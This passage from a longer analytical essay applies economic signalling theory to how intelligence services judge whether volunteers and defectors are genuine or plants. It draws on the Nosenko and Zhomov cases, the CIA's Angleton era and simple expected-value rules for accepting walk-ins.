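In Akerlof's used-car market, the owners of good cars keep them because they can't prove the cars are good. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains the economics prize that Akerlof and Michael Spence shared that year, credits Spence with showing that people in this position can instead pay for some visible action that proves their quality.

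In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagines an employer who can't see how productive applicants are. Some are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Applicants can buy education, which in this example doesn't make anyone more productive. Each unit costs a less productive applicant 1 and a more productive applicant 0.5, perhaps because more productive applicants find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

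Suppose "enough" means 1.5 units:

- A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 to raise his pay by 1, so he doesn't bother.
- A more productive applicant spends 0.75 to raise his pay by 1, so he gets the education.

The employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive therefore turns out to be right. The same happens with any requirement between 1 and 2 units. Below 1, everyone gets the education, and above 2, nobody does. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 doesn't improve the sorting, but the more productive applicants have to get more education to prove the same thing.

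Education signals productivity only if more productive people can get it more easily. If it were equally hard for everyone, Spence points out, all applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

### When a sign is worth trusting

In *Trust as Type Detection* (2001), the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta apply similar ideas to trust. They separate the question of whether a person is trustworthy from the question of whether the signs of trustworthiness are reliable. Officers who have confirmed that a volunteer's document is real have made some progress on the second question, but they still have to ask whether an opponent would have let a plant bring it.

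Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013), in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, give the condition for a reliable signal as a formula. In words, it is:

honest person's gain from being trusted > cost of the signal > impostor's gain from being trusted

A dealer who knows that a car is a lemon can't afford to offer a three-year guarantee on it. Evidence can separate two groups if they differ only in what they gain by supplying it, as in this formula, or only in what they give up to supply it, as with Spence's applicants.

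With plants, both the costs and the gains differ, and most of them fall on the service that sent the plant. A sign is therefore useful to a recruiter if:

1. it costs a genuine volunteer less than he gains by being accepted, and
2. it costs the plant's sender more than the sender gains by having the plant accepted.

If the first condition fails, genuine volunteers stay away. If the second fails, plants can supply the sign too.

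Even a sign that meets both conditions may not be worth asking for. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland in which some people could pay to signal that they were trustworthy. Having this option didn't raise overall trust, and under some conditions it lowered it. They explain that many people who stood to gain by cheating behaved honestly anyway, so there was less need for a signal.

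A recruiter with a good pool is in much the same position. Say a genuine volunteer is worth 100 units to him and a plant does 200 units of harm. If 95 of 100 volunteers are genuine and he accepts everyone, he gains 8,500 units. A test that stops all five plants but also puts off 19 of the genuine volunteers leaves him with 7,600.

### Feed material as a cost

Suppose an opponent would lose 50 units by letting a plant hand over a certain document. The opponent withholds the document if having the plant accepted is worth 30 units, but releases it if acceptance is worth 60, for a net gain of 10 units.

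The pool without fabricators has 20 genuine volunteers and ten plants. Eight of the plants are worth 30 units to the opponent and two are worth 60. If all the genuine volunteers can bring such a document, a recruiter who insists on one will be left with the 20 genuine volunteers and two plants, so the share of plants falls from 33% to 9%. But the two remaining plants are the ones the opponent most wants him to accept, so they may well be the most dangerous.

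The recruiter also has to judge the document by how much the opponent loses by giving it away, which can be very different from how secret or useful it looks. The opponent loses little by giving away a plan it is about to abandon or a secret the recruiter already knows. It can also recover some or all of what it loses by supplying feed material. If a plant gives away an operation worth 50 units, but the operation still achieves 40 units' worth of its purpose, the opponent loses only 10.

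### Five ways to judge a defector

CIA officers argued for at least ten years about whether Yuriy Nosenko was a plant. Nosenko, an officer in the KGB's domestic counterintelligence branch, first approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962. When he returned in January 1964, he asked to defect and said he had been responsible for the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had assassinated President Kennedy two months earlier. He said the KGB had wanted nothing to do with Oswald.

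In *Nosenko* (1987), an article for the CIA's in-house journal, CIA officer Richards Heuer uses the dispute to compare five ways of deciding whether a source is a plant. Heuer was not neutral. He had at first suspected Nosenko but later decided that he was genuine, and *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, a tribute in the same journal, reports that Heuer feared his position in the affair would hold back his career.

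| Approach | What the analyst asks | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Did the opponent have a reason to send a plant, and the means and opportunity? | A plant is possible | That the opponent actually sent one |
| Anomalies | Are there gaps, contradictions or odd coincidences? | Something needs explaining | That deception is the explanation |
| Litmus test | Does the source agree with one already known to be reliable? | Strong evidence either way, if the known source really is reliable | Anything, if it isn't |
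| Cost accounting | Would the opponent have given this much away? | The source is genuine, if the price was too high for the opponent | That a source who reveals little is a plant |
| Predictive test | If he is a plant, what should happen next? | Whether the theory survives a chance to fail | Much, if nothing further is going to happen |

The officers who suspected Nosenko had good reason to worry. The KGB had run agents high up in British and West German intelligence, and Soviet counterintelligence had caught two of the CIA's best sources. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected six months before Nosenko's first approach, predicted that the KGB would send someone to discredit him. Nosenko then reported on about ten of the operations Golitsyn had described. He also said the KGB had caught one of those two sources by tracing letters, which suggested that the CIA had no traitor to look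 for.

All of this was consistent with Nosenko being a plant, but it showed only what the KGB could have done. As Heuer points out, most people have the motive, means and opportunity to cheat on their taxes but don't. In three of the most important cases that both men had reported, it was Nosenko's more detailed information that allowed Western services to stop the KGB's operation, which would be a strange result if he had been sent to mislead them.

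Tennent Bagley, the deputy chief of the CIA's Soviet division, wrote an 835-page case against Nosenko that included hundreds of gaps and discrepancies. For example, Nosenko had given three different dates for joining the KGB. He lied about the date to hide that failing an exam in Marxism-Leninism had delayed his graduation by a year. Heuer notes that a man with a prepared story would surely have memorised such an important date. Other contradictions were the CIA's fault. An officer with mediocre Russian recorded "code machine repairman" as "mechanic", and when Nosenko corrected this two years later, his questioners criticised him for changing his story.

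Many of the anomalies were about as likely in an honest source as in a plant. Their number impressed people, but anomalies with a likelihood ratio of 1 provide no evidence either way, even if there are a hundred of them.

Once Nosenko's accusers had decided he was a plant, they suspected any other source who supported his story. One was Yuriy Loginov, a KGB officer with a false identity who had volunteered to the CIA in 1961. Heuer writes that this reasoning led to wrong conclusions in about a dozen cases. All of them depended on the verdict about Nosenko, so they were not independent mistakes.

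Nosenko identified or gave leads to 238 Americans and about 200 other foreigners who had interested the KGB. He also told the CIA where the KGB had hidden microphones in the American embassy in Moscow. The Americans tore out walls and found 52, of which 47 were still working. Bruce Solie, the security officer who re-examined the case in 1967 and 1968, concluded that Nosenko was genuine mainly because his information was so valuable.

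Bagley replied that the KGB would have lost little by letting Nosenko reveal the microphones, since Golitsyn had already reported that the embassy was bugged. But Golitsyn had said so only in general terms, and Nosenko's details were needed to persuade the State Department to open up the walls. Bagley was right to ask what the KGB had lost, but he seems to have underestimated it.

The weakness of cost accounting is that the analyst has to know how much the opponent would sacrifice. Heuer warns that some goal could always be important enough to justify any sacrifice. The method may therefore work well in ordinary cases and fail in the rare ones where the stakes are highest. For example, the document whose release would set the opponent back 50 units rules out a plant worth 30 but not one worth 60.

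A determined sceptic can also explain such evidence away. As the KGB's supposed sacrifices mounted, Nosenko's accusers concluded that it must be protecting someone more important. They looked for traitors at higher and higher levels, and some came to suspect the director of the CIA.

An analyst can make it harder to shield a theory from contrary evidence by writing down its predictions in advance. If Nosenko was a plant, his leads should have pointed to agents who were no longer of use to the KGB. Some did, but a significant number led to valuable agents. Nobody had formally recorded this prediction, so those who believed he was a plant found it easier to explain away the leads that contradicted it.

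A useful prediction must also have a different outcome for plants than for genuine sources. The CIA's experience with Zhomov shows what can happen when the outcome is the same for both.

### The staff-officer rule

One of the main arguments for believing Nosenko was that the KGB would never put one of its own staff officers in the CIA's hands. By the 1980s, many people in the CIA's Soviet division relied on this as a rule of thumb.

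The rule had some basis in how the KGB behaved. Orleans describes two fears that limited its plants. First, officers were afraid to release real secrets in case a superior later decided they had given away too much. After his arrest, Ames said that nobody in the Soviet military would approve releasing even a worthless document, for fear of facing a tribunal and being shot.

Second, the KGB worried that a staff officer who posed as a traitor might become a real one. He would know a lot about how the KGB worked, and the other side would reward him well for it. The KGB's plants therefore usually claimed only occasional access to the most interesting information.

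The rule came from Gerber's 1971 study of the sources Angleton had condemned, where he noted that the KGB had not used a staff officer as a plant in any of the cases. FBI agents separately reached the same view. According to Orleans, nothing public suggests that Gerber meant his observation as a guarantee about the future.

Gerber's finding is weaker support for the rule than it sounds. If most of the people in the study were genuine, few were plants. If there were six plants, and the KGB used a staff officer for one plant in five, there would still be a 26% chance that none of the six was a staff officer.

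### Zhomov's approach

In June 1985 Ames sold the KGB the names of more than a dozen Soviet citizens who were secretly working for the United States. Over the next year and a half the CIA learned that it was losing its sources. To stop the CIA from looking for a traitor, the KGB offered two other explanations. One was that it had technical access to the CIA's Moscow station, such as through a bug, and the other was that its surveillance teams were brilliant and the CIA's officers and sources had been careless. Zhomov's main job was to convince the CIA of the second explanation.

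In December 1986 Zhomov's chief, Valentin Klimenko, reportedly gave him a month to come up with a plan. Zhomov was 32, had worked for the KGB for ten years and spoke almost perfect English. He supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow.

One night in May 1987, Zhomov approached Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief, in the last car of the overnight train from Moscow to Leningrad. He handed Downing recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife, along with a long note. The note described Zhomov's job accurately but left out his name. He wrote that he was frustrated with the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing and that he wanted to go to America. The CIA code-named him GTPROLOGUE.

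The note also set out the contact plan. On Friday nights Downing was to park outside one of several restaurants or cinemas and leave his car unlocked with his briefcase inside. Zhomov would pretend to search the briefcase on the KGB's behalf, leave documents in it, and take any envelope with a special mark.

This gave the KGB control over almost every contact, and Downing never had a chance to question Zhomov at length. But the plan also made sense for a genuine traitor in Zhomov's position, because meetings with sources in Moscow couldn't safely last more than about seven minutes anyway, and a man who ran surveillance teams could hardly disappear without his own staff noticing.

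In June, Zhomov used the briefcase to warn the CIA about false volunteers, and the first one arrived in July. In another delivery that June, he gave the CIA a complete and accurate list of the sources it had lost in 1985 and 1986, with what had happened to each. He said surveillance had caught them all.

Gerber, who by then ran the CIA's Soviet division, and his deputy Paul Redmond were suspicious of Zhomov but decided to run him. He would be valuable if he was genuine, and if he was a plant, his reports would show what the KGB wanted to mislead the CIA about. This was reasonable, but they did not account for the time the Moscow station would spend on known plants to protect him.

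### What Zhomov's evidence cost the KGB

Much of what Zhomov offered looked too expensive for a plant.

| Evidence | Why it looked expensive | Why it was cheaper than it looked |
|---|---|---|
| A serving staff officer | He could have defected with ten years of secrets. | He never left the Soviet Union, and the KGB controlled his contacts. |
| The warning about false volunteers | It ruined a KGB operation. | The false volunteers still kept the station busy. |
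| The list of lost sources | It came from secret KGB files. | The KGB had already arrested these people, and the CIA knew it was losing sources. |

The first row shows what was wrong with the staff-officer rule. Suppose the KGB would lose 1,000 units if an officer like Zhomov defected. In Geneva or Vienna, he might have a 10% chance of getting away, so the expected loss would be 100 units. In Moscow, the chance might be 1% and the expected loss ten units. If the operation is worth 60 units, the KGB should run it in Moscow but not abroad.

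A staff officer's rank was good evidence only if he could have escaped. Nosenko approached the CIA in Switzerland and then put himself in American hands, so his rank was much stronger evidence than Zhomov's.

Zhomov's warning about false volunteers came true. A fabricator couldn't have arranged that, so it was good evidence that he had some real connection with the KGB. But it was almost no evidence of which side he was on. The KGB would send the volunteers he had described if he was genuine, and would also send them if he was a plant, to make him believable, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

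A better clue was that after those first few months, Zhomov never again delivered information that was sure to hurt the KGB. CIA counterintelligence officers wanted to send him questions that would test him, but some of their superiors worried that sharp questions would "make him mad". When the officers did get to ask some, they found his answers vague or improbable. The CIA accepted his excuse that the best would come after his escape, which let him promise damaging information instead of providing it.

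Even so, a genuine officer might have behaved in much the same way. Someone who wants help to leave a country has an obvious reason to keep something back until he is out. He couldn't name Ames, the secret the whole operation was meant to protect, but that wouldn't have meant much either, because another branch of the KGB ran Ames and a genuine officer in Zhomov's job might not have known about him.

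### The escape test

In November 1989 Sergey Papushin, a former colleague of Zhomov's, defected to the FBI. He recognised GTPROLOGUE from a photograph and told the CIA that Zhomov was happily married and doted on his daughter. This contradicted the story about the failing marriage, although colleagues don't always know the state of each other's marriages.

By April 1990 the five people at CIA headquarters with access to the case were voting informally after each exchange with Zhomov on whether he was genuine. A majority thought he was in only about half of the votes. The agency then decided to settle the matter by offering him what he said he wanted.

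Orleans describes a plan for Zhomov to travel to Estonia and take a ferry to Helsinki, using an American passport that the CIA had altered for him. He agreed, supplied photographs and collected the passport from a hiding place in Moscow. He was due to leave on July 10, 1990, but by July 14 he hadn't reached Helsinki.

That night the new station chief, Mike Cline, took the train to Leningrad with his wife, in case Zhomov tried to explain. A man who may have been Zhomov slipped her an angry note. It said the identity the CIA had given him was too risky to use, and he would lie low and get in touch when it was safe. In Leningrad the Clines were under unusually heavy surveillance, and Zhomov was openly among the people following them. The heads of the CIA's Soviet division concluded that the KGB had controlled him from the start.

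The escape was a good test because it met both conditions for a useful sign. A genuine Zhomov would have gained the new life he had asked for. The KGB would have had to let an experienced officer go somewhere it could no longer control him. But the two possible results were not equally informative. Suppose that 70% of genuine sources would go through with such an escape and 30% would lose their nerve, while only 5% of plants would go. An officer who starts at even odds should then conclude:

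- if Zhomov arrives, there is a 93% chance that he is genuine;
- if he doesn't arrive, there is a 76% chance that he is a plant.

His failure to arrive was therefore weaker evidence than his arrival would have been. The note gave an excuse that a frightened but genuine man might have given, and following the station chief was part of his job. His later career is stronger evidence that he was a plant. He rose to colonel-general in the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and ran the department that works against American intelligence. It's hard to see how he could have done that if he had really been spying for the CIA.

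The test also gave the KGB something. It got an altered American passport to study and learned one of the CIA's escape routes.

Orleans, writing in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, had to rely on public accounts, which sometimes conflict. Two former CIA officers date Zhomov's first approach to June 1988, more than a year later than other sources do. Orleans doesn't trust Klimenko's memoirs, which contradict the English-language accounts on several important points.

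It is unclear how well the operation protected Ames. Orleans found no evidence that the CIA ever considered brilliant surveillance a more likely explanation than a traitor. The KGB may only have wanted to buy time. The CIA's investigators didn't begin to focus on Ames until November 1989, and even then he was one of several suspects. There is no way to tell how much of the delay Zhomov caused.

### How a known test helps the next plant

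Ames had held several posts in the CIA's Soviet division, and at some point he coached the KGB on how to make its plants more convincing. Orleans thinks Ames probably told the KGB about the staff-officer rule, although nobody has proved this.

The rule that staff officers are never plants would have been very useful to the KGB. Suppose that four of the 20 genuine volunteers in the pool are staff officers and none of the ten plants are. A staff officer is then certain to be genuine. Once the KGB learns that the recruiter reasons this way, it uses staff officers for two of its ten plants. Now 20% of genuine volunteers and 20% of plants are staff officers, so a staff officer has the same 33% chance of being a plant as anyone else. A recruiter who still applies the rule will put that chance at zero, which leaves him worse off than if he had no rule.

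Spence's distinction between signals and indices helps explain the mistake. A *signal* is something an applicant can change, such as his education, while an *index* is something he can't, such as his age. A volunteer's rank looks like an index because he can't promote himself. But rank is a signal for an opponent with thousands of officers, because it can choose to send one of a higher rank whenever the operation justifies it.

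One response is to look at how a person behaved before he knew that anyone would judge him by it. Gambetta and Székely (2014), in *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness*, used this idea in an experiment. Their subjects decided how much money to share with someone else before learning that other people would see their decision and then choose whether to trust them. A recruiter can do something similar by checking a volunteer's school records or old friendships, as the Soviets eventually did with "Lieutenant Guber". This works until the opponent starts preparing such records too.

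Keeping tests secret also helps, but it is difficult in a large organisation. In 1991 the CIA formally introduced the Agent Validation System, a standard procedure for checking whether its sources were under hostile control. It can stop officers from skipping checks on a source they badly want to believe. But a standard procedure may also be easier to leak to an opponent than the private doubts of a few experienced officers, and in 1991 Ames was still working for Moscow inside the CIA.

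Some tests still work when everyone knows about them. Spence's applicants know exactly how much education the employer wants, and a car dealer knows what a guarantee is for. These tests work because passing them requires a sacrifice, whereas the staff-officer rule depended on the KGB not changing its practice. In July 1990 the KGB knew what the CIA was asking of Zhomov and had the passport, but he could pass the test only if the KGB let him board the ferry.

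## What is lost when volunteers are turned away

The CIA took three years to settle its doubts about Zhomov, and in the final test it gave the KGB an altered passport and an escape route. A recruiter could avoid such trouble by following conclusion 6 of the argument and refusing all volunteers. Whether that makes sense depends partly on how well he could do without them.

### Where the CIA's best Soviet sources came from

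In June 1976 the CIA ordered a review of the Nosenko case. Five intelligence specialists spent about six months on the review. The resulting internal study is best known for its attack on the "Monster Plot", the agency's nickname for the theory, held by Angleton, Bagley and others, that the KGB was directing a vast deception against the United States.

The reviewers also looked at where the CIA had found its sources on the military plans and strength of its main opponents between 1949 and 1970. It had found none inside the Chinese government but a number in the Soviet Union and the other Warsaw Pact countries, almost all of whom had volunteered. CIA officers liked to say that they had "developed" these sources, meaning they had picked them out and gradually won them over. The reviewers thought it was usually more accurate to say that the sources had picked out the Americans and won them over.

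Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, was an extreme case. According to the reviewers, US officials made it so hard for him to volunteer that he had to write to the Queen of England and President Eisenhower before he could start working for British and American intelligence. His reports were still useful in 1976. Angleton thought Penkovsky was feeding the CIA false information.

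If the CIA had refused every volunteer in those years, it would have lost nearly all its best Soviet-bloc sources. Even so, a typical volunteer may have been of little use. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer, five of them become excellent sources, and the CIA finds no excellent sources in any other way. All its excellent sources are then volunteers, although each volunteer had only a 0.5% chance of becoming one.

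The pattern seems to have continued after 1970. In *America's Soviet Sweetheart*, a review of David E. Hoffman's book about Tolkachev, Murphy (2015) notes that the most valuable human sources on both sides were walk-ins. The CIA at first turned Tolkachev away, but he later photographed thousands of documents about Soviet radar and aircraft for the agency. In 1980 the US Air Force estimated that he had saved it $2 billion in research and development. Fischer argues that Tolkachev was a plant, and if that is right, the CIA should have kept refusing him.

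### A theory that no source could contradict

Analysts normally trust a report more when an independent source confirms it. But if the KGB controls all the sources, it can make them agree. Further reports then add nothing, just as when one fabricator sells the same story to two agencies.

The reviewers' main objection to the Monster Plot was that once officers thought any defector or agent might be part of one grand deception, "there were by definition no longer any valid independent sources," in the words of the CIA study.

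Some officers went further and treated confirmation of a source's information as evidence against him. In 1964 Nosenko suggested that the CIA try to recruit two old friends, both Soviet diplomats. Vladimir Suslov worked at the United Nations in New York, and Vasiliy Vakhrushev at UNESCO in Paris. Both men drank too much, had had trouble in their marriages and enjoyed life in the West. The CIA also had reliable information from elsewhere that they might be open to an approach. In a memo that July, its Soviet division took this as a sign that the KGB was offering the two men to the CIA.

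The agreement between the sources was weak evidence of a plot, though the division's reasoning wasn't absurd. A KGB that wanted to offer the men would probably have dropped hints through more than one source, but people would also have noticed two hard-drinking diplomats without its help.

In Hoffman and Ostermann's *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (2014), the proceedings of a conference about Angleton, veteran CIA counterintelligence officer Barry Royden gives a similar example. Golitsyn had told the CIA about a secret KGB master plan. Nosenko said he knew nothing about it, and Golitsyn concluded that Nosenko was a plant. Later defectors hadn't heard of the plan either and said Nosenko was genuine, so Golitsyn concluded that they were plants too.

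Royden pointed out that the KGB would hardly have told a middle-ranking officer like Nosenko about such a secret plan, so a genuine Nosenko would have known nothing about it whether or not it existed. His ignorance therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, as did the ignorance of everyone who came after him.

### Nosenko's imprisonment

The CIA didn't turn Nosenko away. It took him in without believing him, which was much worse for him.

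After the first meetings with Nosenko in June 1962, Bagley and another officer told headquarters that Nosenko had conclusively proved he was genuine. Bagley then studied Golitsyn's reports on KGB deception, changed his mind and began to build a case against Nosenko.

When Nosenko returned in 1964, the Soviet division planned to "break" him. In February the division's chief assured him that the CIA believed him and promised him money, then told headquarters that he was a KGB agent on a mission. The FBI judged his information "valid and valuable" that same month.

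In April 1964 the CIA locked Yuri Nosenko up in a safe house in Maryland. Bagley told him the agency had known about his KGB mission for two years. Officers questioned him on and off until August 1965, when Bagley told him his position was hopeless. After that, nobody from the Soviet division visited him for almost a year. Helms refused to let the division give him the drug sodium amytal, but twice considered handing him back to the Soviets, who might well have shot him.

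In October 1967, after Yuri Nosenko had spent more than three and a half years in CIA custody, the agency's Office of Security moved him to another place without telling the Soviet division or Angleton's staff. The office gave him a polygraph (lie-detector) test the following August and found no signs of deception. That autumn, both the Office of Security and the FBI concluded that he was genuine. The polygraph result probably shouldn't count for much, because the CIA reviewers who called it his first valid test also called the agency's polygraph-based methods of detecting deception obsolete.

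Few potential defectors can have known about this at the time, so his imprisonment probably didn't deter many of them. The more certain loss was the help he could have given in those years. The reviewers thought he had been very valuable to the United States and would probably have been more so if the CIA had handled him properly.

### The case for Angleton

Bagley never accepted this verdict. In his contribution to Hoffman and Ostermann, he said a KGB general had told him about being invited to help run Nosenko as a plant. Royden replied that former KGB officers in Moscow were a poor source of honest information about their operations against the United States.

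Bagley also defended Angleton more generally, saying that critics had invented most of his supposed excesses. He said the CIA turned away no Soviet-bloc volunteers or defectors in Angleton's time and never stopped its operations against the Soviet bloc. By his count, the KGB had at least two spies inside the CIA in those years. He thought the greater harm came later, when Angleton's successors started giving sources the benefit of the doubt. His example was Cuba, where he said all the CIA's sources turned out to be under Cuban control.

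Edward Epstein, a journalist who met Angleton about 80 times, thought he was wrong about many things but right about how easily an opponent can deceive an intelligence service. Epstein described what Angleton called a "deception loop":

1. An opponent passes a false story through several channels.
2. Analysts doubt part of it.
3. A spy inside the service tells the opponent which part they doubt.
4. The opponent changes that part and tries again.

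After a few rounds, the story fits everything the analysts are willing to believe. They also want to believe it because they have spent years developing the sources and building their own reputations.

Royden accepted that the KGB had penetrated the CIA and used false stories to protect Ames. But he thought governments have too many other sources of information for one or two agents to mislead them on a massive scale. John McLaughlin, another CIA veteran, broadly agreed but warned that one or two influential reports can still sway major decisions. Curveball's reports did this even though no opponent or spy was helping him.

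It's hard to say how far Angleton's suspicions held back the CIA's work. The CIA reviewers ran out of time to trace the effect through old case files, but wrote that they had no doubt they could have shown it. The head of the Soviet division kept pressing for new cases, and the agency occasionally tried to follow up on Suslov and Vakhrushev. But the CIA's inspector general reported in 1968 that the division had become known for "excessive pessimism". William Colby, the director who forced Angleton out, told his son that the agency was "frozen solid", though he may have been justifying his own decision.

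Critics also dispute Bagley's claim that nobody was rejected, pointing to Loginov, the KGB officer who fell under suspicion because he had supported Nosenko's story. According to *Spy Swap*, Loginov spent two years in prison abroad and was then returned to the Soviet Union in July 1969, to his dismay, in exchange for eleven West German agents. Moscow exiled him but did not imprison him. Bagley said others had badly misreported the case.

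Even if Bagley was right that the CIA turned nobody away, the reviewers could still be right about the damage. A service that accepts a genuine volunteer but ignores what he says gains little more than if it had turned him away.

### Too much suspicion, then too little

Gerber's 1971 study was part of the fight inside the CIA over Angleton's theories. It found that most of the condemned sources were probably genuine, and this finding won strong support after Angleton left in 1974. Orleans writes that the finding helped make the Soviet division willing to pursue human sources again.

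But the CIA seems to have overcorrected. Redmond, who was Gerber's deputy in the 1980s and later ran CIA counterintelligence, wrote that the reaction against Angleton destroyed counterintelligence at the agency. Officers refused to believe that their sources might be fabricators or under hostile control, particularly when a promotion depended on those sources. Redmond and Bagley agreed about what happened after Angleton, though Redmond also blamed Angleton for paralysing operations earlier.

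The CIA rejected too many genuine sources under Angleton and accepted too many false ones under his successors. One likely reason is that it became less suspicious without getting much better at telling the two apart. The result depended on who was in charge. The 1976 reviewers found that in the 1960s the CIA had no written criteria for judging whether a Soviet defector was genuine, and no written procedure for analysing what he said.

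### The same fear in Moscow

Soviet intelligence made similar mistakes. Royden cites a book by Genrikh Borovik, who saw the KGB's file on Kim Philby. Philby was a British intelligence officer and one of the Cambridge Five, a group of Soviet spies who were some of the best agents the KGB ever had. In 1943 Elena Modrzhinskaya, a KGB counterintelligence expert, became convinced that he was really working for the British. The KGB accepted this and told its London office that all five were under British control.

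Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, refused most volunteers until about 1960, when headquarters intervened. Serov, who led the GRU at the time, wrote that the change soon produced results. X came forward in 1960 and D in 1961, and both delivered valuable secret documents that the GRU would probably have missed under its old practice. Serov had reason to stress the successes of a change made under his own leadership.

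The Russians still feared plants in 1993, when they rebuffed Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent. He had spied for the GRU from 1979 to 1981, then volunteered to the KGB in 1985 and stopped in 1991. The US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) calls him the most damaging spy in FBI history. He betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed.

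The inquiry confirms that Hanssen made a "clumsy and aborted" approach to the GRU in 1993. Police1, a news site for police officers, adds that he went up to a Russian in a parking garage and tried to hand over a package of classified material. The Russians feared a set-up and formally protested to the US government. The FBI investigated but did not identify Hanssen. Fox News' *FBI Ignored Russia Tip on Hanssen* gives a similar account based on a separate inquiry led by William Webster, a former director of the FBI and CIA.

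The Russians had some reason to fear a trap, since the FBI could easily have sent a man with a package to a garage to catch a Russian officer holding secret papers. But Hanssen was in the highest post he ever held at the FBI, and while there he broke into colleagues' computers and read highly sensitive files on Soviet counterintelligence. He didn't spy for Moscow again until 1999, when he volunteered to the KGB's successor. He might not have spied steadily through those six years even if the GRU had welcomed him, since he had stopped by choice before.

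The protest was a worse mistake than the refusal. By complaining, the Russians gave the FBI a lead that might have exposed a man who had served them well. The Soviet attaché in Stockholm made a similar mistake in 1959, when he reported two would-be volunteers to the Swedish defence ministry. A recruiter who is unsure about a volunteer can refuse without telling the volunteer's employer.

### When accepting a volunteer makes sense

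These cases suggest that refusing volunteers can be expensive, but accepting plants can be expensive too. A simple rule puts the two together. If the recruiter has to decide at once, he should accept a volunteer when

chance he is genuine × value if genuine > chance he is false × loss if false

The value and the loss are both relative to what would happen if the recruiter refused the volunteer. The table shows how large the value has to be.

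| Chance the volunteer is genuine | Accept if his value is more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times the loss |
| 20% | 4 times the loss |
| 50% | the loss |
| 60% | two thirds of the loss |
| 90% | one ninth of the loss |

In the invented pool without fabricators, 12 of the 20 eager volunteers were genuine, or 60%. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a genuine volunteer is worth 100 units and a plant does 200 units of harm. By accepting an eager volunteer, the recruiter can expect to gain 60 units and lose 80, so he should refuse, even though the volunteer is probably genuine. If a genuine volunteer were worth 150 units, the expected gain would be 90 and the recruiter should accept.

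A volunteer who is probably a plant may still be worth accepting. If he has only a 20% chance of being genuine, the risk is justified when his information would be worth five times the loss a plant would cause.

When a genuine volunteer is worth 100 units and a plant does 200 units of harm, the recruiter should accept the hesitant and refuse the eager. Eight of the ten hesitant volunteers were genuine, so he can expect to gain 80 units and lose 40 from each of them. If a genuine volunteer were worth 500 units, he should accept both groups. A weak sign like eagerness can change the decision only when the expected gain and loss are close before he considers it.

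The value of volunteers is probably the hardest number to estimate, because a few are worth far more than the rest. Suppose 19 of the 20 genuine volunteers are worth 20 units each and the other is worth 5,000. Accepting everyone, including the ten plants, produces 5,380 units of value and 2,000 of harm. But if the exceptional volunteer doesn't turn up that year, the recruiter loses 1,620 units. After a few such years he might well decide that volunteers are a waste of time, and then refuse one as valuable as Tolkachev.

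The recruiter also needs to estimate carefully how much harm a plant could do. The harm may be small if the plant meets only one officer, whom his side has already identified, and enormous if his reports reach a president who is deciding whether to go to war. The recruiter can often reduce it by limiting what a new source learns and how far anyone relies on his reports.

### Limited contact while testing

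A recruiter can usually talk to a volunteer, give him very little, and decide later. Serov recommended this, quoting the proverb "Seven times measure; cut once." The rule instead assumes that the recruiter has to say yes or no straight away.

His officers tested people in several ways, most of them cheap:

- X left only a home telephone number. The officers used it to find out his name and job, arranged a meeting, and then stopped him on his way there, so that anyone listening to the call would be waiting in the wrong place.
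- D agreed to meet in town, but the officers stayed away and secretly watched. He arrived with a bundle and nobody seemed to be following him.
- M sold documents one at a time, with no promises on either side, until his case officer had won his trust.
- An Austrian called Sh offered films of American weapons tests. The officers checked his name and paid for his trip to West Germany. The film he brought back showed equipment that had already appeared in magazines, so they lost only his travel costs.

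Suppose the recruiter has the pool of 20 genuine volunteers and ten plants, where each genuine volunteer is worth 100 units and each plant does 200 units of harm. If he accepts everyone, the gains and losses cancel out, so he does no better than by refusing everyone. Now suppose he tests everyone first, which catches eight plants and puts off two genuine volunteers. Each test uses staff time worth ten units, and each plant he catches has already learned enough to do 30 units of harm.

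| | Units |
|---|---|
| 18 genuine volunteers accepted | +1,800 |
| Two plants accepted | −400 |
| 30 tests | −300 |
| Harm from the eight plants caught | −240 |
| **Total** | **+860** |

The result depends heavily on the quality of the tests. If they caught only three of the ten plants, the gain would shrink to ten units.

Testing can also endanger genuine volunteers. The officers asked D to bring his documents to a Soviet building, where an opponent would have little chance to stage an incident. This was dangerous for D, a heavy gambler in an important military job, because Serov thought counterintelligence was bound to be watching such a man. They tested X similarly by asking him to visit an embassy house a second time, and he refused.

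Delay can be just as harmful. A man called A offered documents about aviation to a Soviet air attaché. An inexperienced officer let him leave without arranging another meeting, so the officers had to telephone him. He brought a valuable document, but Serov believed that the calls and visits had attracted attention. The officers soon received a warning that further contact was risky and dropped him. A quicker and better-planned test might have kept him.

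Limited contact also tends to grow. In November 1964 Helms asked Bagley what the CIA could gain from Vakhrushev if the KGB was offering him. Bagley and a colleague said they could take whatever the KGB was willing to give away and sort the good from the bad. Helms replied that the CIA had been trying to do that with Nosenko for months. Twenty-three years later, the CIA accepted Zhomov on similar reasoning, and its Moscow station ended up spending most of its time on plants.

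A recruiter can guard against this by deciding in advance how long a test will last and what result would end it. He may still find it hard to stop, especially if he always expects the next meeting to settle the question.

### Why services still advertise for volunteers

After Angleton, the CIA became more welcoming to Soviet walk-ins, and *Spy Swap* says the agency encouraged them to earn their defection by staying in their jobs for a while. Intelligence services now appeal publicly for volunteers. In May 2025 the CIA released Mandarin-language videos urging Chinese officials to contact it, and in February 2026 it released another aimed at Chinese military officers. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, opened a dark-web portal called Silent Courier in September 2025.

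These appeals show opponents and swindlers where to go, so by premises 1 to 3 the appeals should make the pool of volunteers worse. They can still make sense under the decision rule, especially if the services have few other ways to reach well-placed people in China or Russia.

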